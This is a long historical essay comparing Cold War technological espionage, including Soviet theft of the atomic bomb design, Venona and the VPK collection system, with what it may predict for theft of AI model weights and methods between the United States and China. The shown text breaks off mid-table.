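# Technological espionage between open and closed societies: the Cold War record and what it predicts for American and Chinese AI

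## Open societies, closed societies and the two purposes of technological espionage

Technological espionage is the secret collection of information about another country's science, industry and weapons. Both sides practised it throughout the Cold War. The Soviet Union and its East European partners obtained a great deal of Western technology, much of it from people who worked in Western laboratories and firms. American and British services had few such people inside Soviet science and came to depend on aircraft, satellites and listening equipment. *Seduced by Secrets*, Macrakis's study of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, treats reliance on instruments as the American style of espionage and reliance on human spies as the Eastern bloc's.

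The usual explanation, which American officials also gave at the time, is that the West was open and the East was closed. In May 1960, days after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Secretary of State Christian Herter complained in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* that Soviet leaders had "almost complete access to the open societies" of the West and used espionage as well. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in his *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that the Soviet Union was a closed society against which the ordinary tools of information gathering were not adequate. Both men were defending flights through Soviet airspace, so they had good reason to emphasize the contrast. Their explanation may still be right, but testing it requires some care in defining terms.

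### Openness as a matter of degree

In an open society, people travel, publish, change jobs and meet foreigners with little state control. In a closed society, the state controls these activities. American intelligence officers called the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China "denied areas". In his chapter on science and technology in Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection of essays, former intelligence official Clarence Smith describes them as efficient police states that severely restricted movement and contact with outsiders.

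No country was completely open or completely closed. The United States classified documents, required licences before anyone could pass certain technical data to a foreigner (even in conversation), wrote conditions into research contracts and refused visas. A panel of scientists and officials reviewed these controls in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). As the panel finished its work, Defense Department officials noticed Soviet and East European visitors at an optics conference in San Diego, and more than 150 of the 626 planned papers, none of them classified, were withdrawn. On the Soviet side, the panel judged that scientific exchanges gave Americans access to the country's science in many key areas.

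Openness also varied by field and by decade. Physicists designed the American atomic bomb at guarded sites under censorship, in a country where most other physics was public. During détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, trade and exchange programmes between the blocs multiplied. So "open" and "closed" are best read as comparisons between two countries in one field at one time.

### People and instruments

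Human intelligence is information obtained through people, such as recruited agents, defectors and volunteers ("walk-ins") who offer secrets to a foreign service unasked. For example, Hans Rehder, a West German physicist at the electronics firm Telefunken, sold company documents to East Germany for 28 years. Macrakis found him in the Stasi's files under the code name "Gorbachev".

Technical collection is the gathering of information with instruments, including by intercepting signals, sampling air and taking images. Soviet missiles radioed measurements to the ground during tests, and American receivers recorded those signals too. Overhead reconnaissance is technical collection from aircraft, balloons and satellites. By September 1964 the American CORONA satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet launch complexes for intercontinental missiles.

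The division of styles was never complete. Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy at the White House, writes in his memoir *The Farewell Dossier* that Soviet buyers bought a quarter of the American grain harvest in 1972 while Soviet intelligence listened in on the grain dealers' phone calls. Macrakis thinks the West underestimated this side of Eastern bloc work.

### Acquisition and assessment

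Technological espionage can serve to copy a rival's technology or to learn what that technology can do, and most accounts do not separate the two purposes. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of export controls, defined espionage in this field as covert activity to obtain information about products and technologies relevant to military systems. That definition covers both a Soviet engineer who wants to copy an American radar and an American analyst who wants to know the range of a Soviet one.

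The engineer's purpose is acquisition, which means getting a rival's know-how or equipment so as to build the same thing. The analyst's purpose is assessment, which means finding out what a rival has built, how good it is and what comes next. A country acquires technology to shorten its lag, the time between the leader and the follower reaching a capability. It assesses a rival's technology to learn how long the lag is, or which side is ahead.

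These purposes call for different material. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviet electronics industry asked for an American machine that tested computer memory chips. Soviet collectors got one, and engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work. A photograph of the outside of the factory would not have helped them do this. A photograph of a missile base, however, can show how many launchers it has, even though it doesn't show how to make a missile.

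The two purposes also have different standards of success. Weiss reports that the Soviet intelligence officers who collected technology filled between two-thirds and three-quarters of their requirements, which he rightly calls impressive, since every item on such a list is useful on its own. Two-thirds is not enough for an analyst watching for a surprise attack. In April 1952 the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, told the National Security Council that American intelligence could give "no real assurance" of advance warning if war came suddenly. After collection, a stolen design is of little use until a factory can produce it, and Macrakis argues that East German espionage faltered at this stage. An assessment needs only a decision-maker who believes it, but it goes out of date as soon as the rival builds something new.

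One document can serve both purposes. The Department of Defense noted that Soviet rules required planners to compare every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it. Planners could therefore use a stolen manual to decide what a project should achieve as well as how to achieve it.

The distinction matters because the best-known Soviet successes and the best-known Western failures mostly involved different purposes, so they are not directly comparable. Those Soviet successes were mostly in acquiring technology, beginning with the atomic bomb design that Klaus Fuchs and others passed from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The Western failures were mostly in assessing Soviet weapons, as American officials did not know how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, how well they worked, or whether they could reach the United States.

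A like-for-like comparison is harder because the West was ahead in most fields, so its services had less reason to steal Soviet designs. James Noren, a retired CIA economist writing in Haines and Leggett, recalls that the agency's analysts found a large and widening technology gap in the West's favour. The Department of Defense, arguing for tighter controls in 1985, thought the Western lead was shrinking, but even it credited the Soviet Union with world leadership in only a few fields, such as chemical warfare. The absence of an American spy comparable to Klaus Fuchs in a Soviet laboratory is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to steal technology from a closed society. Much of the raw material for Soviet assessments of the West was in print.

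### The claim in three links

Leakage is any flow of a country's technical knowledge to a rival, whether through theft, purchase or publication. The claim that open societies leak more than closed ones depends on three premises, any of which could be true while another is false.

One link is how easily outsiders can reach people who hold secrets. From 1972, Soviet delegations toured American firms and laboratories under new cooperation agreements. Weiss writes that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. American intelligence officers had no comparable access to Soviet plants. If contact of this kind was decisive, collectors should have found most of their sources through ordinary trade, travel and science, and should have done worse wherever the state cut off contact. Volunteers, who make the first approach themselves, and spies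 inside heavily guarded projects are harder to explain this way.

The National Academies panel reported a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the unwanted transfer, although officials in the early 1980s feared that the open scientific literature was feeding Soviet weapons programmes. The panel was more worried about the know-how that a visitor picks up by working on a project for a long time. Its members had an interest in keeping science open, but their finding fits the difference between the two purposes of espionage. A rival can use a published budget or test result to learn roughly what exists, which is most of what assessment requires, but seldom to learn how to make it.

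The remaining link is how well the state watches its own people and foreign visitors. Bedell Smith blamed "the efficiency of the Soviet security organization" for the poor state of American knowledge. Weiss found that in the early 1970s American intelligence had no requirement to collect information on technology theft, and officials answered his warnings with "no evidence" and "no interest". Openness probably didn't cause this neglect. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons for Today's Cold War 2.0 with Russia, China*, a 2023 interview, the historian Calder Walton points to plainer causes, namely that Britain's services had tiny resources before the war and the United States had no peacetime foreign intelligence agency until 1947. A government in any kind of society can neglect counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, and an open society can take it up and remain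 open.

### A short timeline, 1941–1991

Haines and Leggett and Weiss supply most of the dates after 1945.

| Year | Event | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Klaus Fuchs joins the British atomic bomb project and begins passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence | Acquisition |
| 1944 | Fuchs moves to Los Alamos | Acquisition |
| 1947 | The United States creates the CIA | Assessment |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, a replica of the American design; President Truman announces the explosion in September | Acquisition (Soviet), assessment (American) |
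| 1954 | The CIA begins a dedicated programme to intercept radar and missile signals | Assessment |
| 1956 | The U-2 makes its first flight over the Soviet Union | Assessment |
| 1960 | Soviet air defences shoot down a U-2 in May; CORONA returns its first film from orbit in August | Assessment |
| 1970 | The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, sets up a directorate for scientific and technical collection | Acquisition |
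| 1972 | Soviet specialists begin touring American firms under détente agreements | Acquisition |
| 1974 | President Nixon bars the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries | Limit on acquisition |
| 1981 | France tells the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who has supplied some 4,000 documents on Soviet technology collection | Western discovery of Soviet acquisition |
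| 1983 | President Reagan makes the control of technology part of his Soviet policy | Limit on acquisition |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | – |

Espionage continued during the three decades between Fuchs's arrival in the British project and the tours of the 1970s. Rehder, for example, was selling documents from the late 1950s.

### What there is to steal in AI

An AI developer holds three things that a rival might want: model weights, algorithmic secrets and model outputs. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models more effectively, and an engineer who knows them can take them to a new employer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,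 argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that such methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He cited a Google employee charged with stealing AI code, who had pasted it into a note-taking application and exported it as PDF files. A rival can use a model's outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It can do this without a break-in if it has enough access to ask many questions.

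Writers were comparing Chinese espionage with the Soviet effort before AI became their main concern. The Diplomat's *Why China’s Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge Than That of the Soviet Union* (2020) uses a 1982 CIA report on Soviet technology collection to compare the two countries. It concludes that China can make better use of what it takes because its economy is more dynamic and its business ties to the West are far closer. *Cold War Computer Arms Race*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes Chinese industrial espionage as "eerily like" the Soviet kind and compares the exchanges of détente with more recent academic and economic cooperation.

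Aschenbrenner also cites an earlier case, from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that made a nuclear reactor possible. According to Aschenbrenner, German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no other figure to check theirs against, turned to heavy water, a mistake that doomed their bomb project. He takes this as proof that secrecy can work. Soviet agents, however, later obtained the bomb design from the same American project that had kept Fermi's result from Germany.

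These comparisons are about acquiring technology. The other half of the Cold War record is the long American effort to learn what the Soviet Union had built, and it bears on how well the United States and China can judge each other's progress in AI.

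## How Soviet agents obtained the design of the atomic bomb

Soviet agents obtained the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it and one of the most closely guarded projects in the United States. The project kept the bomb's designers behind fences at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and censored their letters. A leak from such a closed laboratory is hard to explain by the country's openness alone.

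How the bomb works determined which information was useful for a spy to pass on. An atomic bomb needs a fissile material, whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them. The splitting nuclei release more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. One such material is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Separating it from the almost identical uranium-238 took enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Another fissile material is plutonium, which nuclear reactors make from uranium.

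A uranium bomb can be fairly simple. A gun fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, and together they are large enough to explode. A gun does not work with plutonium, because some of its nuclei split on their own and would start the reaction while the pieces were still coming together. Plutonium needs implosion, in which explosives around a ball of the metal squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. Scientists at Los Alamos had to invent explosive charges, called lenses, that shaped the blast into an even inward wave, and a circuit that fired all the detonators at the same instant.

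### Early warnings from Britain

The first useful reports came from London. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, six physicists advising the British government, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow had the findings by autumn. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in *The New York Review of Books*.

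Soviet leaders did nothing with the report for about a year. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says this was because German armies were driving towards Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Meanwhile Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The self-censorship that Szilard had urged on Fermi kept results from Soviet physicists but helped Flerov guess that the project existed. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small study of whether a uranium bomb was possible.

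### Seven spies

Getting inside the American project took longer. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), describes 1941 to 1943 as barren years for the KGB in America. (The service had other names then, but historians use this one for convenience.) Moscow sent its New York officers a list of leading scientists to recruit, but they recruited none. Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of Los Alamos, rejected every known approach. Boris Podolsky, a well-known theorist, went to the Soviet embassy and handed over a memorandum on uranium separation, but he did not work on the project and would not join it. The KGB had enough theorists at home and wanted people who knew how to turn theory into a working bomb.

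The KGB began to find sources in 1944. The table lists the seven best-known sources. Two of them worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which was a rival of the KGB and told it very little.

| Spy | Work | How he began | What he supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist in the British team, at Columbia University and then Los Alamos | Volunteered in Britain through German communists | Theory of uranium separation, plutonium data, a description of the implosion bomb |
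| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Volunteered while on leave in New York, October 1944 | The implosion design, methods of uranium separation |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | His wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him | Details of the explosive lenses, part of the triggering mechanism |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Joined a family ring run through a lawyer for the Soviet trading agency | Unknown |
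| Russell McNutt | Civil engineer at Kellex, a contractor in New York | Rosenberg urged him to take the job | Design of an Oak Ridge separation plant |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician, Oak Ridge and Ohio | The GRU recruited him in Moscow before the war | Mostly unknown |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist on the project's Canadian branch | Worked for the GRU | Reactor data, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |

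Soviet intelligence placed almost none of these people in the project. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy. The US Army drafted Greenglass and Koval and posted them, with Seborer, to the project because it needed technicians. Koval came closest to being a planted agent. He was born in America, took an engineering degree in Moscow and returned to the United States as a GRU spy in the late 1930s, but Haynes attributes his arrival in the Manhattan Project to "sheer luck". McNutt, however, took his job at a Soviet agent's request. He then refused to move to Oak Ridge, where, as Sarah Pruitt notes on History.com, he would have seen more scientific data, because he had a young family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York.

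Hall learned what the laboratory was making only after he arrived. He was 19 and a communist, and he had to go to some trouble to find a Soviet intelligence officer. According to KGB files that the journalist Alexander Vassiliev copied in the 1990s, he did so because he thought the Soviet Union should stay informed about the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

Fuchs was by far the most valuable of the Soviet agents. Alan Carr's *Oscar Seborer* (2020), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, explains that scientists there could attend meetings across divisions, while technicians learned only what their own tasks required. Fuchs had also worked out the theory of the control system for an Oak Ridge separation plant. Very few senior researchers knew as much about both the weapon and the production of its fissile material.

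Seborer's importance is disputed. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), Klehr and Haynes used FBI files to identify him as the fourth known Soviet spy at Los Alamos. The lawyer who ran his ring told a friend, an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". In a 1947 message, however, the KGB noted that the ring had hardly done any spying. Early press reports such as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) treated him as a source on the bomb's design. Carr checked Seborer's postings and found that he had worked on the circuit that fired the detonators and would have known almost nothing about plutonium, uranium or the physics of the weapon. Carr's judgement that he was a supplementary source at most is more convincing because it rests on laboratory records rather than the lawyer's boast.

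### The couriers

Harry Gold, an American chemist, carried most of Fuchs's wartime material. The KGB chose him because a technical man would get on better with technical sources. To recognize each other at their first meeting, in New York in February 1944, Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and Gold was to wear a pair of gloves and hold a third glove. Gold wrote approvingly in his report of the meeting, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, that Fuchs had evidently worked for the Soviets before.

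The arrangement was fragile. When Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the KGB lost track of him and he did not know whom to contact. Fuchs, its best source, supplied nothing for months, until Gold reached him again through his sister. Gold then travelled to New Mexico to collect papers, and Hall's former college roommate made a similar trip. Greenglass's wife Ruth rented an apartment in Albuquerque, where her husband spent his weekend passes.

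The KGB was short of couriers, so on one of Gold's trips it told him to visit Greenglass as well as Fuchs. A careful intelligence service does not let one courier know two agents at the same site, since his arrest would expose both. The visit succeeded, but it later led to the destruction of the network.

According to *Spies* (Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, 2009), agents passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. That is enough to include plant drawings, measurements and procedures as well as principles. This volume of material mattered because, as Haynes points out, Soviet physicists already understood the theory but lacked the Americans' experience of which engineering methods worked and which were expensive dead ends.

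### Why a guarded laboratory leaked

The Manhattan Project had to hire people with rare skills quickly during a war. Many scientists of that generation had communist sympathies, so a rule against employing any sympathizers would have deprived the project of talent. The Army did act on known party membership in some cases. Julius Rosenberg lost a job at an electronics firm because the Army had identified him as a communist, while his brother-in-law was making parts at Los Alamos.

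The Soviet Union was also an ally. Army and FBI investigators worried most about Germany, which had its own atomic programme, then about Japan and Italy, and about the Soviet Union last. Fuchs joined the project as a member of the team from Britain, another ally. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data* (2021) that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted secrecy partly to hide its cost from Congress.

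The Army and the FBI split responsibility for catching spies. The Army, which guarded the project, did not tell the FBI what it was, and the bureau took about two years to work it out. When Martin Kamen, a chemist on the project, met a Soviet diplomat for lunch in San Francisco, Army and FBI teams collided at the restaurant door because neither knew the other was following him.

Even so, these investigators had some successes. Kamen lost his job. So did Joseph Weinberg, a physicist who had offered secrets to a Communist Party organizer whose house the FBI had bugged. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist already working for the GRU, met an officer whom the FBI was following. The Army called up Hiskey's reserve commission and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. The FBI caught Weinberg and Hiskey by watching the people they approached, while Kamen was under surveillance himself. Nobody was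 watching Hall's roommate or Gold when they went to New Mexico, which is probably why surveillance missed the most important sources.

The KGB was not especially strong at the time. Stalin's purges had killed most of its senior officers assigned to the United States, and by early 1941 only one experienced officer was left there. It had previously avoided recruiting American communists because the FBI would suspect them first. After 1941 it needed results quickly and turned to the Communist Party for introductions. Even a damaged service could do this because the party was legal and its members could meet freely. The country around Los Alamos also remained open. Scientists went home on leave, soldiers had weekend passes, and a courier could take a train to New Mexico without permission.

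### Why two copies mattered

Fuchs and Hall both supplied the implosion design, so the Soviets could check one account against the other. A lone source may exaggerate, misunderstand or work for the other side. Two physicists reporting separately were unlikely to make the same mistakes, and American counterintelligence would have had to control both men to plant a false design. Greenglass, who worked in the workshop, supplied a cruder description that was useful for checking the shapes of the parts.

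The Soviet leadership badly needed this reassurance. Beria distrusted his own scientists as well as his spies. When a physicist showed him a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. The physicist told him to feel its warmth, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. Scientists joked that he kept a list of the punishments each would receive if the first test failed. Holloway doubts the list existed, but the joke shows what they feared. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly.

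The implosion design was also the one the Soviet Union could use. Its plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so a bomb in 1949 had to use plutonium, which required implosion. Holloway thinks that if the uranium had been ready earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simple gun type.

Matching reports from two spies could show that the drawings were genuine, but not that Soviet factories could make what they depicted. According to the New York Review of Books, Khariton's team still checked everything in Fuchs's description for itself.

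### How Kurchatov used the material

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence reports in late 1942. He wrote to his superior that they would let Soviet scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). He could not tell most of his colleagues that the reports existed, so he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, and his colleagues did the experiments and calculations themselves. Some of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, while others admired his intuition.

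One of the most useful things Fuchs told Soviet physicists was how often plutonium nuclei split on their own, which they could not measure because they had no plutonium. The rate was too high for a gun-type plutonium bomb, so they could rule out that design before anyone had spent time on it.

Hiding the source made the intelligence less useful, because a scientist who does not know that an answer comes from a working foreign project has to derive it again and cannot ask the spy a follow-up question. When the files opened in the 1990s, scientists who believed they had solved problems alone learned that Kurchatov had known the answers. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes the bitter Russian dispute that followed between physicists and intelligence veterans over who deserved the credit.

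Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen, was close to a controlled test of how much stolen information helped. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of the American design as it stood in 1946. The Soviet leadership set up two groups, one under Yakov Zeldovich, which saw Fuchs's material, and one under Igor Tamm, which did not. Andrei Sakharov, in Tamm's group, devised the weapon that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Work on the design derived from the American one continued until early 1954 without success.

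The American design for the hydrogen bomb had been wrong. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's reports "must have led to the same failure". The test was imperfect, since the groups exchanged ideas and Fuchs had also passed on radiation implosion, a concept that later proved essential, though neither Soviet nor American scientists saw its importance at the time. Espionage shortened the follower's work when the leader had already found a working design, but otherwise it passed on the leader's mistakes.

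### What the Smyth Report added

On 11 August 1945, five days after the attack on Hiroshima, the US government released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon, and they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. Groves supported publication because a single approved text would make clear what former employees could and could not discuss.

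The Smyth Report described the scale of the American effort and the methods of separating uranium but left out the bomb's design. A careful reader could guess from the omissions which approaches had failed. The historian Michael Gordin argues in his book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the Soviet project used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers drafted into the work. He thinks the officials who opposed publication were more right than wrong.

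The report also eased Kurchatov's difficulty with secrecy. He could show the papers from Los Alamos to only a handful of people, but anyone could read the report because it was published. The spies then filled in what Smyth had omitted. The report alone was not enough to build a bomb, but it made the stolen material easier to use, so it is a partial exception to the National Academies panel's finding that open publication accounted for little of the harmful transfer.

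### How Venona exposed Fuchs

Codebreakers eventually caught Fuchs. Soviet offices in the United States sent encrypted telegrams to Moscow, and the US Army had kept copies since 1939. Soviet clerks added random numbers from a printed pad to each coded message. Nobody can break this cipher if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet services reused some pages, as Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* explains.

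The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* dates the start of the work to February 1943, when Gene Grabeel began sorting the telegrams. Her colleagues found a way into the KGB's cipher in November 1944 but could not read any of the text for almost two more years. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner deciphered a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. The programme was later code-named Venona.

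The agents appeared in the telegrams under cover names. One decrypted message contained a report by Fuchs on the project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Few senior scientists had worked first at Columbia and then at Los Alamos, and in the summer of 1949 investigators concluded that the agent called REST, and later CHARLES, was Fuchs. By then he was a senior scientist in the British weapons programme. The British security service, MI5, began questioning him in December. He confessed on 24 January 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence, according to NOVA Online.

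Fuchs did not know Gold's name but described him well enough for the FBI to find him. Agents searching Gold's home found a map of Santa Fe that he could not explain. He confessed and told them about Greenglass, the soldier in Albuquerque, who then named Rosenberg. The FBI was able to get from Fuchs to Rosenberg because the KGB had sent the same courier to both Fuchs and Greenglass.

The other cases show the limits of this kind of evidence. Venona also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing, and the government would not reveal its codebreaking in court, so he went free. Seborer left the country in 1951, three years before the FBI first heard that he might be a spy. The FBI questioned McNutt but never suspected him of espionage. Codebreakers could read only messages sent up to 1945, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Venona therefore revealed Fuchs's wartime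 spying, but not until about the time the Soviet Union tested the resulting bomb.

### How much time the theft saved

The first American test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. Forty-nine months later, on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its copy of the bomb. Popular accounts such as MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* say that historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years.

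Holloway, whose estimate is the best grounded, thinks that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, mainly because of the quality of Soviet physics before the war. In 1941 Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the same order of magnitude as the British figure. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, which draws on Russian publications, Vladimir Shamberg (2001) describes a strong network of institutes, one of which built Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator. He rejects accounts that credit spies with creating the Soviet bomb. *The New York Review of Books* rates pre-war Soviet nuclear physics less highly and stresses how slowly news of Western discoveries arrived.

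The table shows what each estimate implies for the lag. Holloway's range runs from the start of 1951 to the end of 1952.

| Time saved by espionage | Lag without espionage | Reduction in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 months | 0% |
| 12 months | 61 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 73 months | 33% |
| 16 months (Holloway, earliest) | 65 months | 25% |
| 40 months (Holloway, latest) | 89 months | 45% |

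By the common estimate, spying cut the Soviet lag behind the United States by between a fifth and a third. These figures are informed guesses about what would have happened without spying, and none comes from a model of the Soviet programme.

Gordin accepts that the theft spared Soviet scientists much uncertainty, but he doubts that it saved any time, because they spent so long checking what they received. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so the theft probably saved some time. Haynes says that the Soviet Union built its bomb with a fraction of the American time, money and manpower. This does not fit the official figures that Holloway cites, which show more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet project in 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

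The dates don't suggest that espionage saved the Soviets much time either. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after starting their first reactor in December 1942, and the Soviets took 32 months after starting theirs in December 1946. Kurchatov had a detailed description of the bomb from June 1945, before Trinity, but he had no plutonium, and his first production reactor did not start until June 1948. The Soviet test seemed early to Americans (one 1946 forecast, which Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes, pointed to about 1951), but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947.

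Without stolen information, the Soviet Union might have taken longer than 32 months, because it was poorer than the United States and much of it lay in ruins. But the dates show that a complete design did not let Soviet industry produce plutonium any faster than the Americans had.

The design itself probably saved the Soviet program about a year at most. Scientists at Los Alamos discovered in 1944 that a plutonium gun would not work, and they needed roughly another year to perfect implosion. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists would have discovered the same problem once their own reactors had produced some plutonium, between 1947 and 1949. They would have lost no time if they had found it early enough to develop implosion while the production reactor was being built, but a later discovery would have delayed their first test to 1950 or beyond. Any larger saving must have come from guidance on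 reactors and uranium separation, whose effect is harder to measure.

Other factors mattered as much to the Soviet programme as the spies. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it home, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first reactor. The leadership itself caused the largest delay. Moscow had known since 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but Stalin began a crash programme only in August 1945, after Hiroshima had shown the whole world that the weapon worked.

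Getting the bomb a year or two earlier could still have large consequences. In 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South after refusing for years. According to Haynes, he gave the North Koreans three reasons: the communist victory in China, an American speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, and the Soviet bomb. Stalin also learned from Fuchs's reports that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, too few to defeat the Soviet Union.

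## How the Soviet bloc collected Western industrial technology, and what it gained

The spies inside the Manhattan Project served a single weapons programme, but by the 1970s the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology for its whole defence industry, from fighter radars to photographic film. Engineers requested what they wanted, officials set a priority and a budget for each request, and collectors tried to obtain it. Much of the material they brought back had never been secret.

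Most of what outsiders know about this system comes from the Department of Defense's 1985 white paper, which drew on internal Soviet records. East Germany ran a similar but smaller operation. Its files survived the end of the Cold War, and two economists have used them to estimate how the spying affected East German industry.

### From order to annual report

The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK from its Russian initials, ran the Soviet system for collecting Western technology. Its full members were the ministers of nine defence industries, and it oversaw the research, development and production of every Soviet weapon.

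An order started when engineers in a design bureau, which developed Soviet aircraft, missiles or electronics, asked for a particular Western document or piece of equipment. If the VPK approved, the request became a "requirement" with a priority code, a spending limit and an assigned collector. Requirements often named the Western firm that had the item, and some named a person. In the late 1970s, for example, three ministries jointly asked for memory components for a cruise missile's computer. The VPK gave the order its top code, A-1, set aside up to 170,000 rubles and assigned the job to the KGB. For all such purchases, the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year, which American analysts equated to $1.4 billion of buying power.

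The KGB's technology directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Most of these were trained scientists or engineers posing as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU had no separate technology corps, but it expected all its roughly 1,500 officers abroad to collect technology. For several defence ministries, it probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB did. The Department of Defense attributed this to the GRU officers' technical training, bolder methods and better understanding of what the engineers wanted. Both services passed some orders on to their East European counterparts. Other orders went to bodies that mostly worked in the open, such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology.

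The State Committee also processed the collected material and monitored how industry used it. Each ministry then evaluated the material it had received and estimated how much research money it had saved as a result. The VPK combined these evaluations in an annual report for the head of government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, and sent copies to the collectors so that the intelligence services could see how well they had done. The cycle then began again, with 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements a year.

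During the five-year plan of 1976 to 1980, collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 technical documents. Soviet industry used about half of the hardware and about a fifth of the documents. Soviet evaluators rated 5 to 10% of the fulfilled requirements, or roughly 175 to 350, as the most significant for military research, and intelligence services had met about 90% of that group.

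In a given year, collectors wholly or partly met about a third of the requirements. Unmet requirements could stay on the list, and if collectors met a third of those remaining each year, they would meet about 70% of a list in three years. That is within the range of two-thirds to three-quarters that Weiss reported.

### The F-18 radar

The F-18, an American naval fighter, carried a radar that could find low-flying aircraft from above, even though the ground reflects far more of the radar's signal than an aircraft does. The radar separated the two by speed, since an echo from a moving aircraft comes back at a slightly different frequency from an echo off the ground. It used a mathematical procedure called the fast Fourier transform to sort the signal by frequency quickly enough for a pilot to use the result.

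Soviet collectors obtained documents on this radar, and Soviet engineers used them as the basis for the radars in their next generation of fighters. The engineers borrowed the Fourier transform algorithms, component design methods, terrain-mapping functions and a technique for sharpening the image in real time. The Soviets estimated that the documents saved their aviation and radar industries five years and 35 million rubles. The Department of Defense estimated that the equivalent American research would cost $55 million.

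Soviet engineers also used these documents, along with others on the F-14 fighter, to assess the two aircraft's radars and decide what equipment they needed to counter them.

The department did not name the source of the documents. One candidate is William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, which made the F-18's radar. Bell worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, and the department credited him with a very similar saving of about five years and several tens of millions of rubles.

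Western technology could cut up to five years from a Soviet weapons project at an early stage and up to two from an advanced one, but the department concluded that new weapons still took about as long to reach the armed forces as before. Designers seem to have used the time they saved to make the weapons better. People usually measure the effect of atomic espionage by when new weapons appeared, but this kind of theft could narrow the gap in quality without changing those dates.

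### Which channels needed spies

| Channel | Example | What the collectors needed |
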